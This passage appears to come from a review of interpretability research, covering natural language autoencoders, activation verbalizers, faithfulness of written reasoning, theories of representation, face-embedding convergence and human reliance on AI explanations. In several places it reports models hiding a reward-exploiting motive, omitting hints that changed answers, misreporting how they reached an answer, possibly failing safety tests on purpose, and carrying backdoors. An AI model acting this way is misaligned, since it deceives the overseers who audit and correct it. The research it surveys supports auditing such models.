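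Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these results show some internal state that differs between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes in the same way. Prompts that look artificial but clearly come from real users could help separate a belief about being tested from a response to style. If the measure stayed high on those prompts, it would be tracking style.

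### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

The false details in these descriptions are usually related to the text. For example, one description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text doesn't mention but that concerns the same dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

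Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how far reconstruction depends on individual claims. The test used a published verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen-2.5-7B and a score based on cosine similarity:

score = (cosine − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations. For example, with a floor of 0.5, a cosine similarity of 0.92 would score 0.84. The published pair's actual score was 0.84, but this is not comparable with variance explained.

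Dingeto then changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured how far the score fell. It fell by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims just as often, the true share would be about 7%. The score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depends mainly on the gist.

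Many of the specific facts seem to be missing from the activation. Probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the gist. The verbalizer therefore has little information to use when it writes a name or a date, and the loss doesn't penalise a wrong one that leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial models whose activations had known contents. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, the verbalizer might write "red" whenever the activation encoded "blue", and the reconstructor would learn to interpret "red" as "blue". A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes because it hadn't learned them. To prevent this, Dingeto trained the target model itself to keep chosen facts readable by a linear classifier. New verbalizers then stated those facts almost perfectly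 in the artificial setting, but only 44% to 46% of the time for a small real language model.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separated two tasks that a high reconstruction score may not distinguish. In the first, the reconstructor correctly matched an activation to its description, rather than to descriptions of activations from other conversations, in all 320 comparisons. In the second, it selected the original description over a fluent copy containing one false claim in 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which may be no better than chance. The study counted the originals as true, although they may also have contained errors. It is a draft based on a single published model, but its results are consistent with Dingeto's.

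Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than false details. Suppose a description reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part explains what the activation does, but if it doesn't improve the reconstruction, training doesn't reward its accuracy. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

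Anthropic researchers studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the original answer, replacing them should not have had this effect. Reconstructing an internal state provides no comparable test of what that state does.

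As evidence on the other side, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that false but related claims also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in topic rather than truth. All of these claims were also about the input text, so the result doesn't extend to claims about the model's reasoning. Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is not a reason to believe such claims, but not that the claims are usually false.

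### Does a description add anything to the text?

Even a true description may contain nothing that wasn't already in the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions about simple facts, such as a country's currency. They tested Patchscopes and a trained question-answering method similar to an activation oracle. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the trained method averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model also scored 0.64 when it received only the text and the question. High scores on this test therefore don't show that a method has read anything from the activations beyond what was in the input.

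Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. Verbalizers that had not been trained on the biographies scored zero on every attribute. In a later experiment, they trained only the verbalizer on such biographies. It then named the right favourite food in 45% of cases, although the target model had never been trained on that information. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods, but the verbalizer was evidently drawing on its own training.

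A natural language autoencoder has a similar weakness, which is harder to notice because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. In one experiment, Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this motive. The auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, and in under 3% with other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained traces of the motive. This weakens the evidence that a particular activation expressed the motive, though it doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has one.

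The best evidence that descriptions can add information comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age group, the period a book was written in and an essay writer's native language. Qwen received either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The activations therefore contained information that Qwen didn't report when it read the text.

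The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was in the text. The descriptions helped to extract what Qwen had recognised but didn't state, which is what an auditor needs when no stronger model is available to read the same text.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short phase at the end of training, in which another model rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those it contradicted. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the verbalizer became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false.

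Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but descriptions of how Qwen solved mathematics problems and of a book's period became less useful. Developers who use reconstruction quality to decide when to stop training may therefore end up with a worse tool for audits.

### Written reasoning as a readout

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without any extra tools. This text can be part of the computation, unlike a description of an activation, because the model takes its earlier words as input as it continues. But the written steps may not be what determines the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut this kind of reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same.

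Another test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model mentions using it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, so people relying on the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

Asking a model afterwards how it reached an answer may not reveal what it did. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for prime numbers around the 10,000th, which it couldn't produce without help, and put the answer in the prompt, calling it a "top-secret shortcut". When they later asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to attribute the answer to a clever mathematical trick. Their decoder, which works from Llama's activations, revealed the hint much more often.

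Evidence from 2026 shows several ways in which a model's text and its behaviour can come apart:

- **Unmentioned causes.** In the odd-number experiment, Claude always gave an odd number when the reward formula was absent. The formula therefore changed its answer, although its reply never mentioned it.
- **Ignored results.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features agreed.
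- **Ignored reasoning.** Opus 4.6 sometimes worked through a mathematics problem and repeatedly got 24, but then gave 48 as its answer.

Written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard to solve without it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model facing such a task must put the important steps into its text, where a monitor can find them. This helps a monitor detect a long plan but not a simple preference for even numbers, which a model can act on without writing anything.

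Descriptions of activations are not yet a good substitute for testing causes. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. They removed the square to see whether Qwen's answer changed. Descriptions gave some indication of whether the square had caused a mistake, but neither further training nor a better design improved the results. Karvonen and colleagues found that several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

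### Which states can become words

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method for finding the words that an internal state is likely to lead to. As Gong and colleagues describe it, their Jacobian lens takes into account what later layers do to an activation, whereas the logit lens treats the activation as if it were already final. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to estimate a table *J*, which records how a small change in each number of an activation affects the final activations at the same position and later ones. With *W* as the model's vocabulary table, the reading is

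word probabilities = softmax(*W* × normalised(*J* × activation))

For an activation of (0.2, 1) and the rows used above for "Texas" and "Austin", the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0.2 and "Austin" a score of 1. If, on average, each unit of the activation's second number adds 2 to the first number of the final activation, and each unit of its first number adds 0.5 to the second number of the final activation, multiplying by *J* gives (2, 0.1). Without the normalisation, which doesn't affect the order here, "Texas" now scores 2 and "Austin" scores 0.1.

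Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top-ranked words as those the model is "poised to verbalize". Any part of the activation that *J* maps to zero does not affect the ranking, but it may still affect behaviour. Because *J* is an average, the lens identifies states that usually lead to particular words. It can miss an influence that raises a word's score in some texts and lowers it in others, because these effects can cancel out.

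Gong and colleagues extended the lens to phrases. Their method takes top-ranked tokens such as "black", has the model complete them into candidate phrases such as "black hole", and compares each candidate's vector with the activation. On 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five models. With a related lens, the figure was 54.5%. When the researchers supplied the right phrase as a candidate, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases, so the main difficulty is generating the right phrase.

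The method can reveal differences in a model's internal states even when its answers are the same. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one consistent and one containing a contradiction, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The lens showed "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

Some information may never take a form that a model can express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. An autoencoder's failure to find anything suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the model contains nothing suspicious.

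### A working procedure

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. An investigator can do the same in three steps.

1. **Read for recurring themes.** Describe the activations at ten or so neighbouring tokens and note what keeps coming back. Claims that recur are more often true, though ten repetitions are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because one verbalizer wrote them all and the tokens share a context. It also helps to try several layers. Bazzani and Mossing inserted concepts at Qwen's layer 12, and their verbalizer detected them more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the one it was trained on.
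2. **Check claims against the input.** Discard any name, quotation or event that the text contradicts or doesn't contain. Then give the text alone to another model and ask for the same kind of description. If it produces the same theme, the theme may come from the text and needn't reveal anything about the target model.
3. **Confirm by intervention.** Work out what should change if the hypothesis is true, and test it by changing the prompt or the activation. For changes to the activation, compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size. If the hypothesis concerns the origin of a behaviour, search the training data for the fault it predicts.

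The third step can fail even when the hypothesis is right. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's whole activation at the line break with the reconstructed "mouse" version, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, for which earlier research had located the layer where the model plans its rhymes.

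## When a network's concepts and human concepts differ

Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation as "a man with a beard", but the man in the photograph is clean-shaven and has a shadow across his chin. The description may still be accurate about the network, which may have misclassified the shadow as a beard. Or the network may have no state for beards, only one for dark lower faces. In that case, it represented the photograph correctly and the verbalizer mistranslated its state. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

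### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to neural networks. The vehicle is the part of the network that represents something, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what it represents, such as a beard. Researchers often call both "features". For example, the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are vehicles that people name after their supposed contents.

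Finding the layer that holds the beard direction locates a vehicle, the numbers that carry a representation, but it doesn't settle the content, which is whether the direction stands for beards or for dark chins. Either can change while the other stays the same. Rotating every template changes all the vehicles, but each template still describes the same face. Conversely, two encoders can give the same 512 numbers to quite different faces.

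In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts close equivalents of the first two conditions but leaves out the third, because calling a state a representation or a misrepresentation does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails.

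Information alone doesn't easily explain how a state can be mistaken. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the usual examples, such as smoke carrying information about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict sense of information, a state can carry the information that there is a beard only if there is one, so a state that only carried information could never be wrong. Looser definitions require only a correlation, which allows exceptions.

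A correlation between a network's internal state and a feature of the images rarely settles what the state represents. If nearly every dark chin in the training photographs belonged to a bearded man, a state that correlates with beards also correlates with dark chins. An investigator can separate the two by testing the network on unusual pictures. If the state is weak for blond beards and strong for shadows, "dark lower face" is a better translation than "beard". If it is strong for blond beards and shadows but weak for black beards in bright light, there may be no short English phrase that fits.

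### Readable but unused

The condition on use matters because a probe can find information that has no effect on the network's answer. Suppose a middle layer gives the woman the activation (0.7, 1), where the first number follows the width of her jaw and the second is 1 for glasses and 0 for none. The next layer has one unit, which calculates

output = 2 × first number + 0 × second number = 1.4

A probe that reads the second number identifies glasses correctly every time. But changing that number from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1.4, while changing the first number from 0.7 to 0.2 lowers the output to 0.4. The layer therefore contains information about glasses, which the probe can read but this network does not use.

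Real networks behave in a similar way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that language networks encoded sentence properties that their task did not require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property.

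Changing a network's activations can also support a claim about what they represent. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. They then altered an activation so that the probe read a white piece instead of a black one on a square. The network's next moves fit the altered board. If the activations had only correlated with the board, changing them would not have had that effect.

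Interventions can also mislead. If a third number in the woman's activation also recorded her glasses, and the next layer used that number instead of the second, changing the second would have no effect, wrongly suggesting that the network doesn't use information about glasses. Interventions that do have an effect can mislead too. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which silencing one brain region in zebra finches stopped their singing at once, while permanently destroying it caused only a temporary loss. The sudden change had disrupted other regions, which later recovered. Similarly, when researchers remove part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance, which any effect can establish, from a causal role, which requires predictions about where the effect should appear and what should stay the same.

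Information can affect a system's output without the system using it in Harding's sense. Cosine similarity compares face templates using all 512 numbers, so any trace of head angle in a template slightly changes the score. But the system does not use head angle to identify people; the trace is interference that training failed to remove.

### Does the content depend on the world outside?

Even complete knowledge of a network's weights might not be enough to determine what its states stand for. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that what a state stands for depends partly on the environment and society around the system. They compare this to the value of a banknote, which comes from how people treat the note and can't be explained by examining its paper and ink.

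Suppose a passport office and a casting agency use the same face encoder, and the agency wants a double for an actress. In both places, the similarity score for the actress and her sister is above the threshold. This is a false match for the passport office, but the agency has found a suitable double. The encoder computes the same vectors in both cases, so whether the result is right depends on what people use the score for.

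On this view, known as externalism, an output stands for beards if people labelled the training pictures "beard" or "no beard" and use the output to find beards. If a shadow triggers the output, that is a mistake. The view works less well for a direction in the middle of a face encoder trained only on identities. Nobody labelled the pictures for beards or uses that direction for anything, so facts about society don't determine what it stands for.

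Cappelen and Dever also discuss the objection that a system's output has no content and is only evidence. Tree rings, for example, are evidence of a tree's age but have no content. A similarity score of 0.6 might likewise be evidence that two photographs show the same woman without meaning anything itself. A defender of content can answer that tree rings are never mistaken, whereas a face system can produce a false match. The objector will reply that whoever set the threshold made the mistake. The objection is hard to refute for a bare score, but it is much less convincing when a language model writes "these are two different women", because that sentence has a meaning in English whatever produced it.

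In 2021, Cappelen and Dever hoped to remove the parts of existing theories of meaning that apply only to people, so that one theory would cover both people and machines. They were less optimistic in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). According to some theories, for example, a speaker's intentions fix what an utterance means, and these theories cannot apply to a system without intentions. If AI systems become different enough from people, there may be no single theory that explains the content of both.

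### From concepts to whole thoughts

Most methods in earlier sections name concepts, such as "beard" or "Texas". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system might represent either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition does not show whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. People explain each other's behaviour through such propositional attitudes, chiefly beliefs and desires, and Chalmers wants researchers to interpret AI systems in the same way.

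His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He admits that no broad and reliable technique for producing such a log exists, and he expects the work to take decades.

Chalmers assesses current methods by how far they fall short of such a log. Probes can detect propositions, as in the Othello experiment, but an investigator has to choose each one in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought of, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Written reasoning already consists of propositions, often with goals and probabilities, but it may not reflect the computation. In 2024, Feng and colleagues offered a partial solution. They used separate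 probes for names, for countries and for which name goes with which country, which let them assemble statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes up Chalmers's proposal in another way. It calculates how strongly a neuron counts in favour of a proposition, for example 2.36 for the proposition that a picture shows the digit 3.

Chalmers counts some states of systems without minds as generalised propositional attitudes, such as a thermostat's reading of 60 degrees and its target of 70. This avoids the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or desires because they have no minds.

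A harder objection, which goes back to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, is that several sets of beliefs and desires may explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a language model that answers a question wrongly in a safety test may not know the right answer, or it may know it and fail on purpose. Chalmers would let the investigator look inside the model, which helps. If a probe finds the right answer in the activations and an intervention on that state changes what the model writes, ignorance becomes an unlikely explanation. But internal evidence also needs interpreting, and it may still fit more than one set of attitudes, in which case a thought log would have to list the alternatives.

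Chalmers also accepts that the content of perception may be too rich for language. A log could record that the woman's face is oval, but not everything a picture of it conveys. So whether a network's states can be put into words depends partly on whether networks and people pick out the same things.

### Evidence that networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks improve, their representations grow more alike, even when one network is trained on pictures and another on text, because they all model the same world. The name alludes to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

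To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues encoded 1,024 pictures with a vision network and their captions with a language model, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in both spaces. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. If a picture of a beach shares three of its ten neighbours with its caption, it contributes 0.3. Better language models aligned better with vision networks, which supports the hypothesis. The highest score was only about 0.16, so more than four fifths of the neighbours differed, but chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak alignment.

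Later evidence on whether networks' representations converge is mixed. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained a program to convert one model's text embeddings into another's without giving it any text that both had encoded. The converted embeddings had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the true ones, which would be impossible if the two spaces had unrelated shapes. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that some common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

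For faces the evidence is stronger. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, compared four face encoders and ten general models. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's using photographs of 70% of the people in a collection, then searched for the other 30%, with the query encoded by one model and the gallery by the other. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, four of the pairs gave these results:

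| Models | Right person first, no map | With a rotation | With any linear map | Same-person pairs accepted, 1 false match in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 0.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| CLIP to ALIGN | 0.2% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2 to ViT | 0.7% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 21.0% |
| SAM to InternVL3 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 46.2% | 9.7% |

The last column uses the unrestricted linear map. A rotation is enough to map between ArcFace and AdaFace, so the two encoders arrange faces in nearly the same way and differ mostly in their axes. Nonlinear maps added little. SAM, which was trained to outline objects, fits the others worst, presumably because outlining a face doesn't require identifying the person.

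The claim is weaker for general models, as the last column shows. A map can rank the right person first without separating her clearly from everyone else. When false matches were limited to one in 1,000, most pairs of general models accepted fewer than 15% of the true matches. The maps for general models also transferred less well to different kinds of photographs. When fitted on posed frontal pictures and tested on news photographs, they found the right person 39% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the face encoders.

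Switching to another encoder may not make stolen templates useless. Rubab and colleagues point out that a thief who has photographs encoded by both systems can fit a map between the two encodings and keep using the stolen templates.

The four face encoders could be expected to agree, since they all learned to separate identities in similar web photographs. Their agreement shows that this task has something close to a standard solution, but it doesn't show whether people use the same one.

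### How people and monkeys encode faces

Psychologists described something like an embedding before face encoders existed. In 1991, Tim Valentine proposed that people store faces as points in a "face space" with many dimensions, where similar faces lie close together. In one version of the theory, people encode each face by its direction and distance from an average face; in the other, they encode it by its distances from the faces they already know. Typical faces cluster near the centre, which explains why people confuse them more often than distinctive ones. The theory also explains why a caricature, which moves a face away from the average, can be easier to recognise than an accurate drawing.

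People are worse at telling apart faces from groups they seldom meet. Valentine's theory is that these faces lie close together in a space shaped by other faces. Face encoders have the same weakness, perhaps because those trained on few photographs of a group also place its faces close together.

In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao found a code of this kind in the brain. They recorded 205 cells in the face areas of macaque monkeys while the animals looked at 2,000 computer-generated faces, each described by 50 numbers for shape and appearance. Most cells responded in proportion to a face's position along one direction in this space:

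response = sum of the products of matching entries of the face and the cell's direction

If a cell's direction is (1, 0), the faces (2, 1) and (2, −3) both give a response of 2, although they look different. One cell's response therefore cannot identify a face, but the responses of all 205 cells together could. Chang and Tsao used them to rebuild the faces the monkeys had seen, and the results closely resembled the originals.

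The formula is the weighted sum that a unit in an artificial network computes, so the monkey's brain and a face encoder may use the same kind of code, but for different contents. In 2021, Chang and colleagues compared many models as predictors of the cells' responses to real faces, and networks trained to identify people did badly. A major reason was that training on identities had made the networks less sensitive to lighting, while the monkeys' cells still responded to it. A network trained on general objects did much better. In the same year, Higgins and colleagues found that single cells matched entries in the code of a network trained to rebuild pictures of faces from a few independent factors, such as age. The content of the code may depend on the task, since monkeys use faces for more than identifying individuals.

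People also draw on what they know about a person when they compare faces. In *Using Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Visual and Semantic Information*, Shoham, Grosbard and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 20 famous faces look, either from photographs or from memory, given only the names. They tried to predict the average ratings from three networks: a face network trained further on these 20 people, CLIP, and a language model given the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia page.

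| Predictors | Ratings from photographs | Ratings from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Face network | 35% of variance | 16% of variance |
| Face network and CLIP | 51% | 51% |
| All three | 52% | 66% |

The participants were judging only appearance, yet when they worked from memory, politicians seemed to look like other politicians and entertainers like other entertainers. A face encoder trained on identity labels can get information about people's jobs only from what is visible in pictures. If an operator reads its score as "how alike these two look to me", the score leaves out part of what she means by "alike". The study covers only 20 celebrities, so the percentages may not hold for less familiar faces.

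### Same answers, different insides

Agreement between embeddings is also weak evidence of how networks arrive at them. In 2025, Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and a program bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. One of these networks draws a skull, and the researchers trained another network in the usual way until it drew practically the same skull.

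Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, single weights distorted the picture in ways that had no simple description. They call this kind of internal structure fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one property, such as the face's symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because changing one property disturbs others.

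If large models are like this, the search for a direction that represents "mouth" may fail because the network has no unified concept of a mouth. Kumar and colleagues offer this idea as a hypothesis about large models. Their experiment cannot confirm it, because each network learned to draw only one picture, so training did not require it to represent the mouth separately from the eyes. A face encoder must handle millions of faces in which mouths and eyes vary independently. The smooth changes that SCOUT produced by editing templates also suggest that at least some properties of a face have fairly clean directions.

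Networks also use cues that people ignore. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard residual network chose it 22% of the time. Such differences can shrink, as with a very large vision transformer that Google built in 2023, which chose the shape 87% of the time.

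Networks can classify images using patterns that people can't see. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered small photographs so slightly that people still saw a dog, for example, while a network classified the result as a cat. They labelled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network only on these pictures. Almost all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten categories. The tiny patterns must therefore also occur in real photographs of cats. When a network responds to such a pattern, "cat" is a fair translation of its answer but a poor description of what it detected.

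People can also rely on a feature that a network barely uses. The ArcFace encoder that Zang and colleagues tested gave almost no weight to the mole that lets a person tell a pair of twins apart.

### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people could invent words for a network's internal states when no existing word fits. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so explanations limited to the current vocabulary will miss or distort some of what machines represent. A new word should be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to be informative. It could give people a name for a machine's concept or give a machine a name for a human one.

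Hewitt and colleagues' method adds a word for a concept to a language model as one new token. Engineers collect examples of the concept and train only that token's vector. A user can then put the word into ordinary requests. One new word let the researchers control the length of a model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

In a later experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked a model to define its new words in English. To check a definition, they put it into a request in place of the word and observed whether it had the same effect. Some definitions passed. Some contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, which are words that seem to people unrelated to the new word but change the model's behaviour in the same way.

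These experiments begin with concepts people already have, such as length or flattery, so they show that a model can learn a new word, but not that people can. A word for an unfamiliar concept is useful only if people can learn to apply it.

The best evidence that people can learn a network's concepts comes from chess. In a 2025 study, Schut and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The study had four steps.

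1. **Find directions.** In positions where AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another, they searched its activations for a direction that separated the two.
2. **Keep the new ones.** They kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games.
3. **Test them on a weaker pupil.** They trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly showed the concept. If it did not then choose better moves in new positions of the same kind, they dropped the concept.
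4. **Teach grandmasters.** Four leading players solved a set of puzzles for several concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then solved new puzzles that used the same concepts.

All four players found AlphaZero's move more often in the final set than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. They received only examples, without names or definitions.

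Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one extra puzzle solved. The study also had no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may have picked up the program's general style rather than the particular concepts. A player can also find the right move for a different reason from AlphaZero's. Still, the study shows that experts can learn something useful from a machine's internal states without first having a word for it.

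The same design could work for faces. An investigator could take a direction in an encoder that fits no known word, give it an invented name, and show an operator 20 faces from each end of it. If the operator could then sort new faces much as the encoder does, while a second operator trained on a random direction could not, the invented word would mean to the first operator roughly what the direction encodes. The investigator would still need an intervention to test whether the encoder uses that direction to tell people apart.

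## How much trust a readable account justifies

Suppose the passport system displays "same person, similarity 0.6" with a heat map and a sentence about the eyes. The operator can read this account, but she still has to accept or reject the match. Her trust is an attitude towards the system, which a questionnaire can measure. Her reliance is what she does with the system's answers, and it is appropriate if she accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. An explanation can increase her trust without making her reliance more appropriate.

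### Accepting more, or judging better

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured the two halves of appropriate reliance separately. Each of the 240 participants saw 16 used-car listings and judged whether the asking prices were reasonable. A language model gave advice on every car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received written explanations, and some received two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

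| What participants received | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Advice and extra verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Advice and an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| Advice, extra verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. For the bottom row, it is 0.75 × 77.4% + 0.25 × 35.4% = 66.9%. Accuracy rose because people accepted more of the advice and most of the advice was right. The same change in behaviour from the top row to the bottom would have lowered their accuracy if the model had been right less than about 47% of the time. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups.

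Explanations alone raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but that drop could be due to chance. With the extra verdicts, the drop was larger and statistically significant. Participants treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more reliable when the two agreed.

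Other experiments also find little benefit from explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. AI advice with an explanation improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice alone. In the car experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, those effects would be about 6 points and 1 point. Explanations added 0.05 standard deviations in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest risk.

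One reason for the weak results may be that explanations have opposing effects. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of them saw how much each property of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people gave up a right judgement for a wrong AI answer, and related this to how transparent they found the system:

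total effect = −0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = 0.173

People who found the system transparent made fewer such mistakes when trust and responsibility were held constant. But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both judgments were associated with more mistakes. The experiment varied only whether people received explanations, so these links are correlations and may have other causes.

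*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) similarly reports that explanations users could explore through a dashboard or a chat increased over-reliance, partly because users felt they understood the system and trusted it more. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which doctors took GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

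### When explanations help people reject wrong answers

An explanation can help if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem. *WebXAII* (2025) describes the design of five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people solved mazes with an AI system's help. In the results, published in 2023, people accepted fewer wrong answers in hard mazes when an explanation marked the AI's route. Following the line to see whether it went through a wall was much quicker than finding a route themselves. In easy mazes the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer without it.

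Visible flaws in an explanation can also help readers judge whether to trust an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check besides how convincing the answer sounded.

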